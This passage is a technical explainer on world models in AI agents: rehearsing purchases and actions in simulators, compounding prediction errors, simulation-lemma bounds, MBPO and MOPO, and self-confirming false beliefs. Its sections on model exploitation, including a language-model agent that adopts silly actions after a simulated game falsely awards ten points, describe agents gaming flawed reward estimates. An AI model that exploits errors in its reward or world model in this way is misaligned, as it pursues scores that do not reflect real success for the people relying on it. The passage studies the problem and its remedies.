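When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, this ratio rose to nearly 1. The model could predict what happened after a search much better than it could generate the search results. Since searching a shop does no harm, this suggests that an agent can run real searches and use the model only for steps it can't undo, such as the purchase.

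They tested this use of the model as well. In WebShop, buying an item ends the task, whether or not it was the right item. Before buying, the agent asked the world model what would happen, and bought the item only if the model predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping. Every agent completed more tasks with this check, but by very different amounts:

| Agent | No check | Up to 2 checks | Up to 10 checks | Up to 50 checks |
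|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

The strongest agents gained only a few points, perhaps because they already made fewer bad purchases. Many checks often gave worse results than a few. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks fill the agent's context with unusual material, which changes how the agent acts and makes the model's predictions less reliable.

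Rehearsal can also replace some of the recorded experience that agents train on. Li and colleagues trained one agent on 1,000 successful episodes from the real SciWorld and another on 1,000 from the world model, and the two did equally well. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone. But the world model had learned from 40,000 real episodes, so a developer who wants to train only one agent would do better to use those episodes directly. Building a world model makes sense when many agents will use it, or when the recordings already exist.

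The same accounting applies to a stronger claim from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that an agent trained in simulation did better than one trained in a real environment. The task was to collect facts from the web and arrange them in tables. A perfect table scores 100, and missing or wrong cells lower the score. An agent with 35 billion parameters started at 34.0. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, it reached 50.3 with a simulated search engine and 45.6 with a live one.

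The two kinds of training differed in more than whether the search engine was real. The developers had told the simulator to give only partial answers in its search results, so the agent had to open pages to complete its table. The number of pages it opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0. Real search results often contained enough information, and the agent trained on them opened only 1.5 pages per task. The simulator thus made training harder and taught the agent a habit that suited the test. The simulated questions were also about invented facts, such as sales of smartphones that don't exist, so the two agents presumably trained on different questions. Removing some of the text from real search results might give a similar benefit. The comparison also covers only the first 60 steps, and training with the real search engine might have caught up later.

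In another experiment, the developers trained agents to use software tools, and simulation helped much more when they controlled what the simulator returned. When the simulator had no special instructions, the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on one test and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on another. When the simulator was given a description of each environment's hidden state and told to introduce errors and incomplete results, the scores rose to 36.1 and 33.8.

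The simulator had learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions. Its developers say they intend it to provide situations that real environments rarely produce, not to reduce costs. This is a reasonable use, but the result doesn't show that their agent needed less real experience overall.

### Agents with an exact simulator

In all of these experiments, an agent might have failed to benefit because its world model was inaccurate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by using a copy of the environment in its current state as the simulator. An agent could try an action in the copy, see the actual result, and then decide whether to take the action for real. The study tested nine vision-language models (language models that also accept images) on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without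 falling through a hole, finding a place in a 3D building, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban.

Each model ran in three modes. In the first, it wasn't told about the simulator. In the second, it could use the simulator but didn't have to. In the third, it was instructed to simulate every action before taking it. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and the last column shows how often a model used the simulator at least once in the second mode.

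| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Used when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 99.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |

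Six of the nine models did worse when they had the option of using the simulator. The losses are given as up to 5% in the paper's summary, but Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator in almost every task, lost 8 points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one and two points. GPT-5's average gain was small, but its score rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, with small losses or almost no change on other tasks. A preview should help most in these two games, because one wrong move can lose them.

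Every model did worse on average when it had to use the simulator, but the turn limit confounds this result. Each task allowed 15 turns, and in the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, simulated actions use up turns just as real ones do. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it made about 12 simulated moves in an average of 14 turns, which would leave about two real moves, too few for most of the tasks. GPT-5 did best of all on the frozen lake when it had to simulate, with 91%, but it needed fewer than six turns on average there, so the limit hardly mattered. The fall in the other tasks probably comes partly from the lack of turns and partly from poor use of the simulator.

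Agents also often used the simulator poorly when it was optional. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare episodes with and without the simulator and label why the simulator had helped or hurt. Its main labels agreed with human judgment in about 82% of 60 cases. Agents often repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress, and some misread the simulated result. According to the paper's summary, agents misused about 15% of predicted rollouts. Episodes with more simulator calls were also less likely to succeed, though this may be because agents made more calls on hard tasks.

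Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, such as where objects are relative to one another. Here the simulator was a video model, which generates scenes from a text prompt and can get them wrong. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

When the simulator helped on these questions, it mostly did so by confirming the model's initial answer, which is a problem if that answer is wrong. For example, an agent might wrongly predict that a cup would appear to the left of a lamp from the other side of a table, and request a video of that view with the cup on the left. The video model may generate exactly that, which would seem to confirm the mistake. Qian and colleagues recommend that agents simulate several possible answers and compare each with what they can see. In the example, the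 agent would request one view with the cup on the left and one with it on the right, and check which fits the original image.

The models that Qian and colleagues tested had no special training in using a simulator, and newer models may do better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives some reason to expect this. It trained an agent to predict the results of actions, then tested it on tasks in a computer terminal with no further training. The agent completed 39.6% of the tasks, up from 33.3% before the training. The predictions it wrote down before acting were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. Some of the gain could come from extra practice at reasoning in general, because the comparison is with the same agent before training.

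### Actions the agent rejected

These success rates don't measure how often a rejected action would really have failed. To count the errors saved, we have to compare the agent's action with the one it would have taken without its model. Counting every rejected plan as an error avoided would give too high a number. In the grid with the pit, 256 of the robot's possible plans began with a fall, but rehearsal saved it at most one fall, and none if it would have gone up anyway.

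An agent's records don't show how many errors its world model prevented, because the blocked actions were never carried out. Suppose a shopping agent proposes 100 purchases and its world model blocks 30. Of the other 70, 50 turn out to be right and 20 wrong. If all 30 blocked purchases would have been wrong, the model prevented 30 errors. If 20 of them would have been right, it prevented 10 errors and 20 good purchases. The agent's records would be the same in both cases.

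Li and colleagues ran the agent with and without the check, which measures the check's overall effect but doesn't fully explain it. A blocked agent goes on shopping, so a higher success rate could mean that the model blocked the right purchases, or that any delay gives the agent time to find something better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could block the same share of purchases at random and see whether success rises as much. They could also carry out the blocked purchases, since WebShop is a test site where no real money is spent. With an exact copy of the environment, as in the tasks of Qian and colleagues, the record already includes the outcome of each rejected action, at least where the environment has no randomness.

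Researchers can't safely test a rejected action on a physical robot, because it could cause the accident that the model predicted. They can instead compare the number of accidents with and without rehearsal, but measuring rare accidents requires many more trials than most robot experiments have. A robot with a true accident rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 trials without an accident.

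## Why planners favour actions their model gets wrong

An agent's world model is never exactly right, and planning makes its errors matter more in two ways. First, errors build up when the model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions, even if the agent considers only one plan. Second, when the agent compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, it tends to pick a plan whose predicted outcome is better than its real one, even if every plan is a single step long. Researchers call this second problem model exploitation.

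### Errors that build up over a rollout

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets a whole rollout right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, for 50 steps and about 13% for 200 steps.

Real models can do better than this, since some errors don't affect the plan. They can also do much worse, because a wrong prediction may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model then has to predict the next step from it. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example using a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's moving bullseye earns 10 more. The world model predicts every pixel from the current image alone. When a bullseye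 is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't predict where it will go, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

The model with the lowest possible error at predicting one step ahead was useless for planning. It got the bullseyes wrong in the second image of a rollout. The player can score without hitting a bullseye, but this seemingly small error led to more errors in the third image, because no real game would produce the second. After a few steps, the model gave the targets little chance of still being there.

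The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how far wrong a predicted value can be. In words, if the model is nearly right about the next state and reward in every situation, then it is also nearly right about the value of any policy, but the possible error grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

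|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's true value and V̂ is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward, and ε_T is the largest total error in the probabilities of the next states. If the model moves 1% of the probability from one next state to another, both probabilities are wrong by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the term for transition errors grows with the square of this horizon, so these errors matter more than reward errors.

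The table shows the bound for a model that predicts rewards perfectly and misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Two values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100, so a bound of 99 is almost useless, and a bound of 9,990 on values below 1,000 is completely useless. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof counts another 1% as misplaced at every step, until the total passes 100%. Their own proof tracks the probability that is still in the right place, which is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps (the same 60% as before when t is 50). This gives

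|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

This bound is provably the smallest possible under the same assumptions. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until it breaks down permanently, with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. With γ at 0.99, a model that leaves out breakdowns predicts a value of 100, but the true value is about 50.

These bounds apply to a single fixed policy. If the agent uses the model to choose its policy, it can lose up to twice as much, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the agent chooses.

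### The best of a hundred guesses

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each with a true value of 0. The model's prediction for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which overestimates that plan's value by about 2.5 on average. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 plans and 3.9 with 10,000, so it grows as the planner compares more plans.

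The problem is smaller when plans differ a lot in their true value. If one plan is worth 10 points more than the rest, the planner will nearly always choose it, and its predicted value will be about right on average.

The problem is worse when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose the model has plenty of data on 50 of the 100 plans, so its errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1, but little data on the other 50, where the standard deviation is 2. On average, the highest predicted value will be about 0.2 in the first group and about 4.5 in the second. The planner will choose a plan from the second group almost every time, although all 100 are worth the same. Choosing the plan with the highest prediction therefore leads the agent into the situations where its model has the least data.

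Long rollouts also make the problem worse. If each predicted reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the total for a 25-step plan has an error with a standard deviation of 5, and the highest-scoring of 100 such plans looks about 12.5 points better than it is.

An agent that trains a policy inside the model, instead of searching before each move, has the same problem. Training makes an action more likely when the model predicts a high reward for it, even if the prediction is wrong.

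### Ten points for dancing

An experiment with a language model playing a text-adventure game shows how one false reward can change what an agent does. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to keep what it had learned from repeated attempts at a game. One copy of the model, the teacher, could read a record of the earlier attempts. Another copy, the student, learned to make the same decisions without the record. To give the student more decisions to learn from, the researchers tried letting the teacher play on in a world model, which was the same language model prompted to write the game's responses.

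In one rollout of a game called Detective, the teacher's character was in a closet, and the teacher chose to dance as a silly action. The world model generated a message saying that the player couldn't dance there, but also that the score had gone up by ten points. The teacher concluded that amusing actions earn points, and chose to sing next.

One move in the real game would have exposed the mistake, but in the rollout the ten points counted as evidence for the action. The student learns from the teacher's decisions, so it could have picked up the habit too. If the world model had wrongly taken ten points away, the teacher would probably have stopped taking silly actions. The policy moves towards actions the model overrates and away from those it underrates, so it can exploit the model's errors without comparing 100 plans. Gou and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't estimate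 how often it happens.

### Better predictions, worse plans

A model can fit the recorded data better and still lead to worse plans, a problem researchers call objective mismatch. It can happen because ordinary training reduces the average error over the data, while a plan may depend on a few predictions that hardly affect that average.

Suppose the delivery robot took the corridor on 99 of every 100 recorded trips, and the ramp still has its old surface. Two models predict the values of the two routes as follows:

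| | Corridor | Ramp | Average error per recorded trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −5 | −14.5 | |
| Model A | −5 | −3.5 | 0.11 |
| Model B | −5.5 | −12 | 0.52 |

Model A fits the data much better than model B, but a robot that plans with model A takes the ramp, while one that plans with model B stays in the corridor.

In Shooter, two models can score the same on one-step predictions from real images but differ in how well they support planning. Talvitie describes a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first when it starts from a real image. It still makes reasonable predictions from a garbled image, so the targets remain in its predictions and the agent can plan.

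Developers can instead train a model to support good decisions. MuZero partly does this, because its model has to predict only rewards, values and policies. Talvitie argues that tuning a model purely for control performance loses some of the benefits of learning a model.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) deals with compounding errors by keeping rollouts short. Its method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), picks a real state from the replay buffer, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from that state, and trains the policy on the predicted transitions. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the environment and retraining the model on the results. A 1,000-step task doesn't need a 1,000-step rollout, because rollouts can start from any state the agent has visited.

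Janner and colleagues prove a guarantee for rollouts of this kind:

η ≥ η_branch − 2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π / (1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ]

Here η is the policy's true return, η_branch is its return with branched rollouts, and r_max is the largest possible reward. ε_m is the model's error on data collected by the old policy, and ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since then. As k grows, the first two terms in the bracket shrink because longer rollouts depend less on how the old policy behaved, and the last term grows because more of the steps come from the model.

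Going from k = 0 to k = 1 lowers the first two terms by a total of ε_π / (1 − γ), but raises the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ), which is at least twice as much. Each further step lowers the first two terms by even less, so the guarantee is strongest at k = 0, when the agent doesn't use its model.

Janner and colleagues recognize this and attribute it to an overly pessimistic assumption about how fast the model's error grows as the policy changes. They measured the error and found that it grew more slowly for models trained on more data. They then derived a second bound that uses ε_m′, the model's error under the current policy. Under this bound, one more step helps whenever γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m′. With γ at 0.99, ε_π at 0.1 and ε_m′ at 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m′ is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero again.

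MBPO is still a standard method. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once engineers trust the model enough, they often train the policy on 5 to 20 times as many predicted transitions as real ones.

Gou and colleagues found some support for short rollouts with language models. In Detective, the student scored 43 out of 100 when the teacher's rollouts ran for up to 100 decisions, and 72 when they had two decisions with one predicted response between them. It scored 83 when the teacher made a single decision from a real point in the record, which needs no world model. Over five games, single decisions averaged 50 and two-decision rollouts averaged 40. But in one game, Acorncourt, the student scored 54 with two-decision rollouts and 35 with single decisions, so using the model isn't always harmful.

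Short rollouts limit how far errors compound, but the policy can still exploit errors within the few steps that remain. The ten points for dancing came from a single predicted response. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) makes a similar criticism of MBPO. A fixed rollout length also doesn't account for models being more reliable in some states than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) presents a version of MBPO that estimates where the model is reliable and adapts its rollouts accordingly.

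### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Some agents have to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. Such an agent can't discover its model's mistakes by acting on them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore train the policy on a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough, the policy's return in the penalized model is never higher than its real return. A policy that does well in the penalized model must then do at least as well in reality.

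This guarantee can require a very large penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, Yu and colleagues' formula gives a λ of 99 when u is the share of probability that the model misplaces. An error of 1% then subtracts 0.99 from a reward that is at most 1. A useful agent will usually need a smaller λ, which loses the guarantee.

The agent also doesn't know the true error, so it has to estimate u. It can use the disagreement between several networks (an ensemble). Suppose five networks predict rewards of 8, 3, 9, 2 and 8 for one action, and all predict 5 for another. The first action has the higher average, 6, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 2.9. With λ at 1, its penalized reward is 3.1, while the second action's stays at 5, so the planner chooses the second. In the example of the 100 plans, subtracting about 2.25 standard deviations from each prediction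 would, on average, cancel the advantage of the unfamiliar plans.

According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Yu and colleagues tried only a measure of aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the outcome) in the original MOPO, and later researchers tried other measures based on ensembles. The choice matters because a penalty on randomness discourages an agent from actions with uncertain outcomes even when its model predicts the probabilities accurately. A penalty on disagreement within the ensemble discourages actions that the models have learned little about. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to real robots with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge).

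Penalties based on disagreement between networks fail when all the networks make the same mistake, because the networks then agree and the penalty is close to zero. These penalties also discourage unfamiliar actions that would turn out well as much as those that would turn out badly.

### Training the model on its own mistakes

Another approach is to train the model to recover from its errors. In a method called Hallucinated Replay, the agent takes the same actions in the model and the environment in parallel. The model learns to predict the next real state from its own predicted state, even if that prediction is wrong, rather than from the current real state as in ordinary training. In Shooter, the model would receive an image with a garbled target and learn to predict that an intact target comes next.

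Talvitie proves that in a deterministic environment, the model's error on this task limits its value errors more tightly than ordinary one-step error does. The proof covers rollouts where the actions don't depend on the state, such as when the agent picks them at random.

The method can go wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin lands heads in the environment and tails in the model, and then stays as it fell. Starting from tails, a perfect model predicts that the coin will still show tails. But the training target is heads, so training penalises the correct prediction. Talvitie notes that this problem affects any method that compares separate random rollouts from a model and an environment.

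Learning to recover from errors doesn't by itself prevent model exploitation. However, Talvitie's full algorithm also collects new data in the environment, and half of its starting points are situations that the latest policy reaches. If the policy has learned to exploit an error, the training data will soon include what really happens when the policy does so. The algorithm must be able to reset the environment to chosen situations, which is easy in a video game but hard with a physical robot.

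### The case for long rollouts without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual advice to keep rollouts short and penalize uncertainty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. In their opening example, an agent chooses between two levers, but its recorded data cover only the first, which gives a reward half the time. Ensemble disagreement is about ten times as large for the second lever, so an agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls the first, even if the second would give a reward every time.

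Their alternative is to train the agent on many different models that fit the recordings, and to give it a memory. The second lever is better in some of these models and worse in others, so the agent learns to try it a few times and then stay with whichever lever gives more reward. The agent loses a little reward by trying the second lever if it is worse, but gains a lot if it is better.

One argument for long rollouts is that they make the agent depend less on its estimate of the rewards that come after the rollout ends. This estimate is also a learned prediction, and without a penalty it tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight after a 5-step rollout but only 8% after 256 steps. A longer rollout relies more on the rewards predicted within the rollout, which can be more accurate if the model generalizes well.

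The resulting algorithm, NEUBAY, uses 100 networks and stops a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. On most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues shortened rollouts by lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. On the same tasks, a small penalty barely changed the score (80.4), but the largest one they tried lowered it to 57.4.

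These results show that long rollouts can work without a penalty, but not that they are generally better. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. The best method with a penalty or similar caution averaged 83.6 on the walking and running tasks. On a set of maze tasks, NEUBAY scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best model-based alternative. A penalty helped greatly on some tasks, raising the score on one from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY did best with low-quality recordings, where the best actions are often missing, and worst with recordings that covered a narrow range of behaviour.

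NEUBAY still includes some caution, since it uses ensemble disagreement to determine when to stop relying on the model. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common practice in the field but impossible for an agent that has only recordings.

### Which errors get corrected

An agent that keeps learning while it acts can correct an overly optimistic estimate, because the estimate leads it to try the action and observe the results. Suppose the robot has crossed a ramp 100 times with one slip, and the surface then wears down until the true slip probability is 0.25. The estimate of 0.01 makes the ramp look better than the corridor, so the robot keeps using it and starts to fall. If it counts every crossing, its estimate should pass 0.06 after about 27 more crossings and about seven falls, and it will switch to the corridor.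 A robot that didn't record its falls, or whose model no longer changed after deployment, would keep using the ramp and falling.

When the model underestimates the value of an action, the robot avoids that action and collects no data that would correct the estimate. A penalty for uncertainty can have this effect even when the prediction is favourable. Suppose five networks give a new ramp an average predicted value of −4, with a standard deviation of 3. The corridor is worth −5, so the ramp looks better. With λ at 1, the penalty lowers the ramp's value to −7 and the robot takes the corridor, although the spread in predictions could have been a reason to try the ramp once. The robot records no ramp crossings, so the spread and the penalty are just as large on the next trip.

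## How avoiding an action preserves a false belief about it

A robot that underrates a ramp stays off it and learns nothing more about it. The error can last as long as the robot does if four things are true:

1. The planner takes only the action that the world model rates best.
2. The agent observes only the outcomes of the actions it takes.
3. The model changes only in response to observed outcomes.
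4. Those outcomes neither raise the model's rating of the avoided action nor lower its rating of the chosen action far enough to change the choice.

Under these conditions, the agent rates the same action highest on every trip, so it keeps choosing it. A false belief is self-confirming when it lasts because it leads the agent to avoid the observations that would refute it. This can happen even if the agent reasons well, since the chosen action is the best one according to its model, and that model may be the best it could have given its data.

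The argument shows only that a false belief can last. How often this happens depends on the situation, and a small example gives the frequency in one case.

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A always gives 5 points. Route B gives 12 points with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, which is 8 on average. The robot doesn't know this. Its world model predicts that each route will give the average number of points it has given so far. The robot tries each route once, and from then on takes the one with the higher average.

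One robot in three gets nothing on its first trip along B. Its average for B is 0 and its average for A is 5, so it never takes B again. The other robots get 12 and go back to B. If one of them gets nothing on its second trip, its average for B is 6, which is still above 5, so it takes B a third time. The table shows the results for all the robots after at most three trips along B.

| Results on B | Average | Next route | Share of robots |
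|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, for good | 9 in 27 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 4 | A, for good | 2 in 27 |
| 12, 0, 12 or 12, 12, 0 | 8 | B | 8 in 27 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | B | 8 in 27 |

By the third trip, 11 in 27 robots (41%) have stopped choosing B, and each of them loses an average of 3 points per trip from then on. A few more stop later, after longer runs of bad luck, and the total levels off at about 46%. The rest keep choosing B, and their estimates approach 8.

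Each trip gives unbiased information, so after one trip each, the robots' estimates of B average exactly 8. In the long run, the average falls to about 4.9. Robots that get a 12 on their first trip collect more data, which brings their estimates down, while robots that get a 0 collect no more data, so their estimates never go up.

Overestimates don't last, as with the robot that overrated the worn ramp. If B gave a reward of 12 only a third of the time and 0 otherwise, it would be worth 4 on average. Robots that happened to get 12 on their first try would keep choosing B until the zeros brought their average for it below 5.

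More planning wouldn't help the robots that gave up, because their rollouts would only repeat the low estimate.

### How well the premises hold

Few agents always take the action they rate best. PETS acts at random during its first trial, and MuZero picks its moves with some randomness. Even a little randomness helps a lot in the example of the two routes. If a robot picks its route at random on one trip in 20, it takes B about once in 40 trips. A robot that got 0 the first time it took B then has a 2/3 chance of getting 12, which would raise its average for B to 6, so that it chooses B again. But developers may not want random actions from a robot near a staircase or an agent with access to a bank account, and some turn off the randomness when they deploy an agent.

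Agents can sometimes see the outcomes of actions they didn't take. A fleet of robots that pools its data is much less likely to wrongly avoid B than a fleet that copies one robot's model. If 100 robots each try B once and pool their results before choosing, their average will almost certainly be above 5, and all of them will take B. But if one robot tries B and its developers copy its model to the other 99, there is a one in three chance that all 100 avoid B.

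The model can also change without new outcomes from B. An engineer might correct it, or the robot might read a notice about the new surface on the ramp. If the model is a neural network, training it on trips along A can shift its prediction for B, because both predictions depend on the same weights, but the shift won't necessarily make the prediction for B more accurate.

The most important exception is generalization, in which the agent uses data about one action to correct a belief about another. Suppose the robot knows that the average payoffs of the two routes add up to 13, perhaps because they share a fixed amount of traffic. After learning that A's average payoff is 5, it can infer that B's is 8 without trying it.

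*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that a greedy agent, which always takes the action that looks best, succeeds in problems with a property called self-identifiability. In such a problem, an agent that keeps taking an inferior action learns enough from that action alone to recognize that it is inferior. The paper also proves that any reasonable algorithm would succeed there, so the greedy agent does well only because the problem is easy. If the payoffs of two routes, A and B, are unrelated, no number of trips along A will reveal that B is better.

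Finally, the agent may leave its chosen action because that action gets worse. Suppose route A drops from 5 points to 3 after 100 trips. A robot that gave up on B with an average of 4 for that route will go back to it after about 100 more trips, when its average for A falls below 4. A robot that gave up on B with an average of 0 will stay on A. Its belief about B is further from the truth, so A would have to get much worse before the robot tried B again.

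### A blocked path and a shortcut

This last exception explains why Sutton and Barto's Dyna agents found a way round the closed path in one maze but missed the shortcut in the other. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports the original results. An agent moves on a grid, earns 1 point each time it reaches the goal, and then returns to the start. For every real step, it also takes ten steps in its model.

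In the blocking experiment, Sutton closed a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Each time a Dyna-Q agent walked into the barrier, the real result replaced a stored prediction, and planning then lowered the estimated value of the squares leading to it. On average over 50 runs, the agents found the longer path after about 800 steps.

In the shortcut experiment, the long path stayed open and the standard Dyna-Q agent kept using it. Only a version that received a bonus for taking actions it hadn't tried recently found the shortcut.

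In the shortcut maze, the long path led to the goal as the standard agent's model predicted, so the prediction error on the agent's own data was zero. An engineer who monitored only prediction errors would have found no sign that the model was wrong.

Sutton's standard agent always took the move with the highest value. The textbook version occasionally moved at random, but that didn't help either. Suppose one move in ten is random, with four directions to choose from, and the gap is five squares away in a direction the agent rates as worse. The chance of moving toward the gap on any given step is then 1 in 40, and the chance of doing so five times in a row is about 1 in 100 million.

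In the blocking experiment, Sutton also tested a third agent, Dyna-AHC, which keeps its policy separate from its values and gradually strengthens or weakens its tendency to take each action. After the path closed, this agent received almost no reward for the rest of the experiment. Its preference for the old moves had probably become too strong to reverse in the time available.

### Models that are right only about the actions in use

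Control engineers proved a general version of this result in the 1970s while studying certainty equivalence, a method in which a controller fits a model to its data and then acts as if the model were true. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents such as DreamerV3 work in much the same way, because they fit a world model to real data and then train the policy inside it.

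Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, considered a controller that chooses among a finite number of candidate models, one of them true. Each candidate comes with its own policy. At every step, the controller picks the candidate that best fits the data so far and takes the action its policy recommends. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the controller settles on a model p̂, with policy π̂, for which

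p̂(s′ | s, π̂(s)) = p(s′ | s, π̂(s))

for all states s and s′. In words, the model ends up right about the actions that the controller actually takes. Its predictions about all other actions can be wrong.

Mete and colleagues describe an earlier result by Mandl, which shows that the controller finds the true model if every pair of candidate models makes different predictions for every action in every state. Any action then helps the controller tell the models apart. This condition is very strong, and even the two-route example doesn't meet it, because a model in which B's reward is 4 and one in which it is 8 make the same prediction about A.

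Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to stay in the middle of a corridor. At each step, its distance from the middle is x and it makes a steering correction u. Its next distance is ax + bu plus random noise with a variance of 1, where a is how much of the old distance remains if the robot doesn't steer, and b is how strongly the robot responds to steering. The penalty at each step is x² + u², so the robot should stay near the middle without steering too hard.

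The true values are a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, but the robot believes that a = 1.25 and b = 0.75. Under that belief, the best policy is u = −x, and the robot expects its next distance to be 1.25x − 0.75x = 0.5x on average. The true average is 0.8x − 0.3x, which is also 0.5x. The prediction is right at every step, so the robot has no reason to change its belief however long it drives. Its penalty is 2.67 points per step, as its model predicts. If it knew the true values, it would steer less than half as hard and reduce the penalty to 2.16.

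*Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) gives a short argument that such a robot can overestimate the lowest achievable cost but can't underestimate it. The model is right about the actions in use, so it correctly predicts the cost of the current policy, which is the best policy according to the model. The best policy in the real environment costs the same or less. In the corridor, the robot believes that 2.67 is the lowest achievable cost. Errors that survive in this way are pessimistic about what the agent could achieve, which agrees with what happened on the two routes.

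Campi and Kumar also report that a controller that fits its model by least squares can, with positive probability, settle on a false model and incur a cost strictly above the optimum, even when the set of candidate models is finite.

These theorems apply to agents that have unlimited data, see the whole state, and have the true model among their candidates. A neural network trained on camera images can be wrong even about actions it takes all the time. DreamerV3 doesn't fit the theory exactly either, because its training encourages some randomness in its actions. Mete and colleagues say this randomness is often not enough when rewards are rare.

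### Incomplete learning in prices and bandits

Economists and statisticians call the same failure incomplete learning. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) study a decision maker who repeatedly estimates one unknown number and then acts as if the estimate were correct. They prove that the estimates can converge, with positive probability, to a wrong value that leads the decision maker to choose an action that gives no information about the number.

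Suppose a seller knows that an average of 100 people buy at a price of 10, but doesn't know how sales depend on the price. At price p, average sales are 100 − θ(p − 10), where θ is the number of customers lost for each unit of price. If the seller believes that θ is 10, they will charge 10 because they expect that price to bring in the most revenue. At that price, average sales are 100 whatever θ is, so the sales figures can't correct the belief. If θ is really 5, the best price is 15, which would raise average revenue from 1,000 to 1,125.

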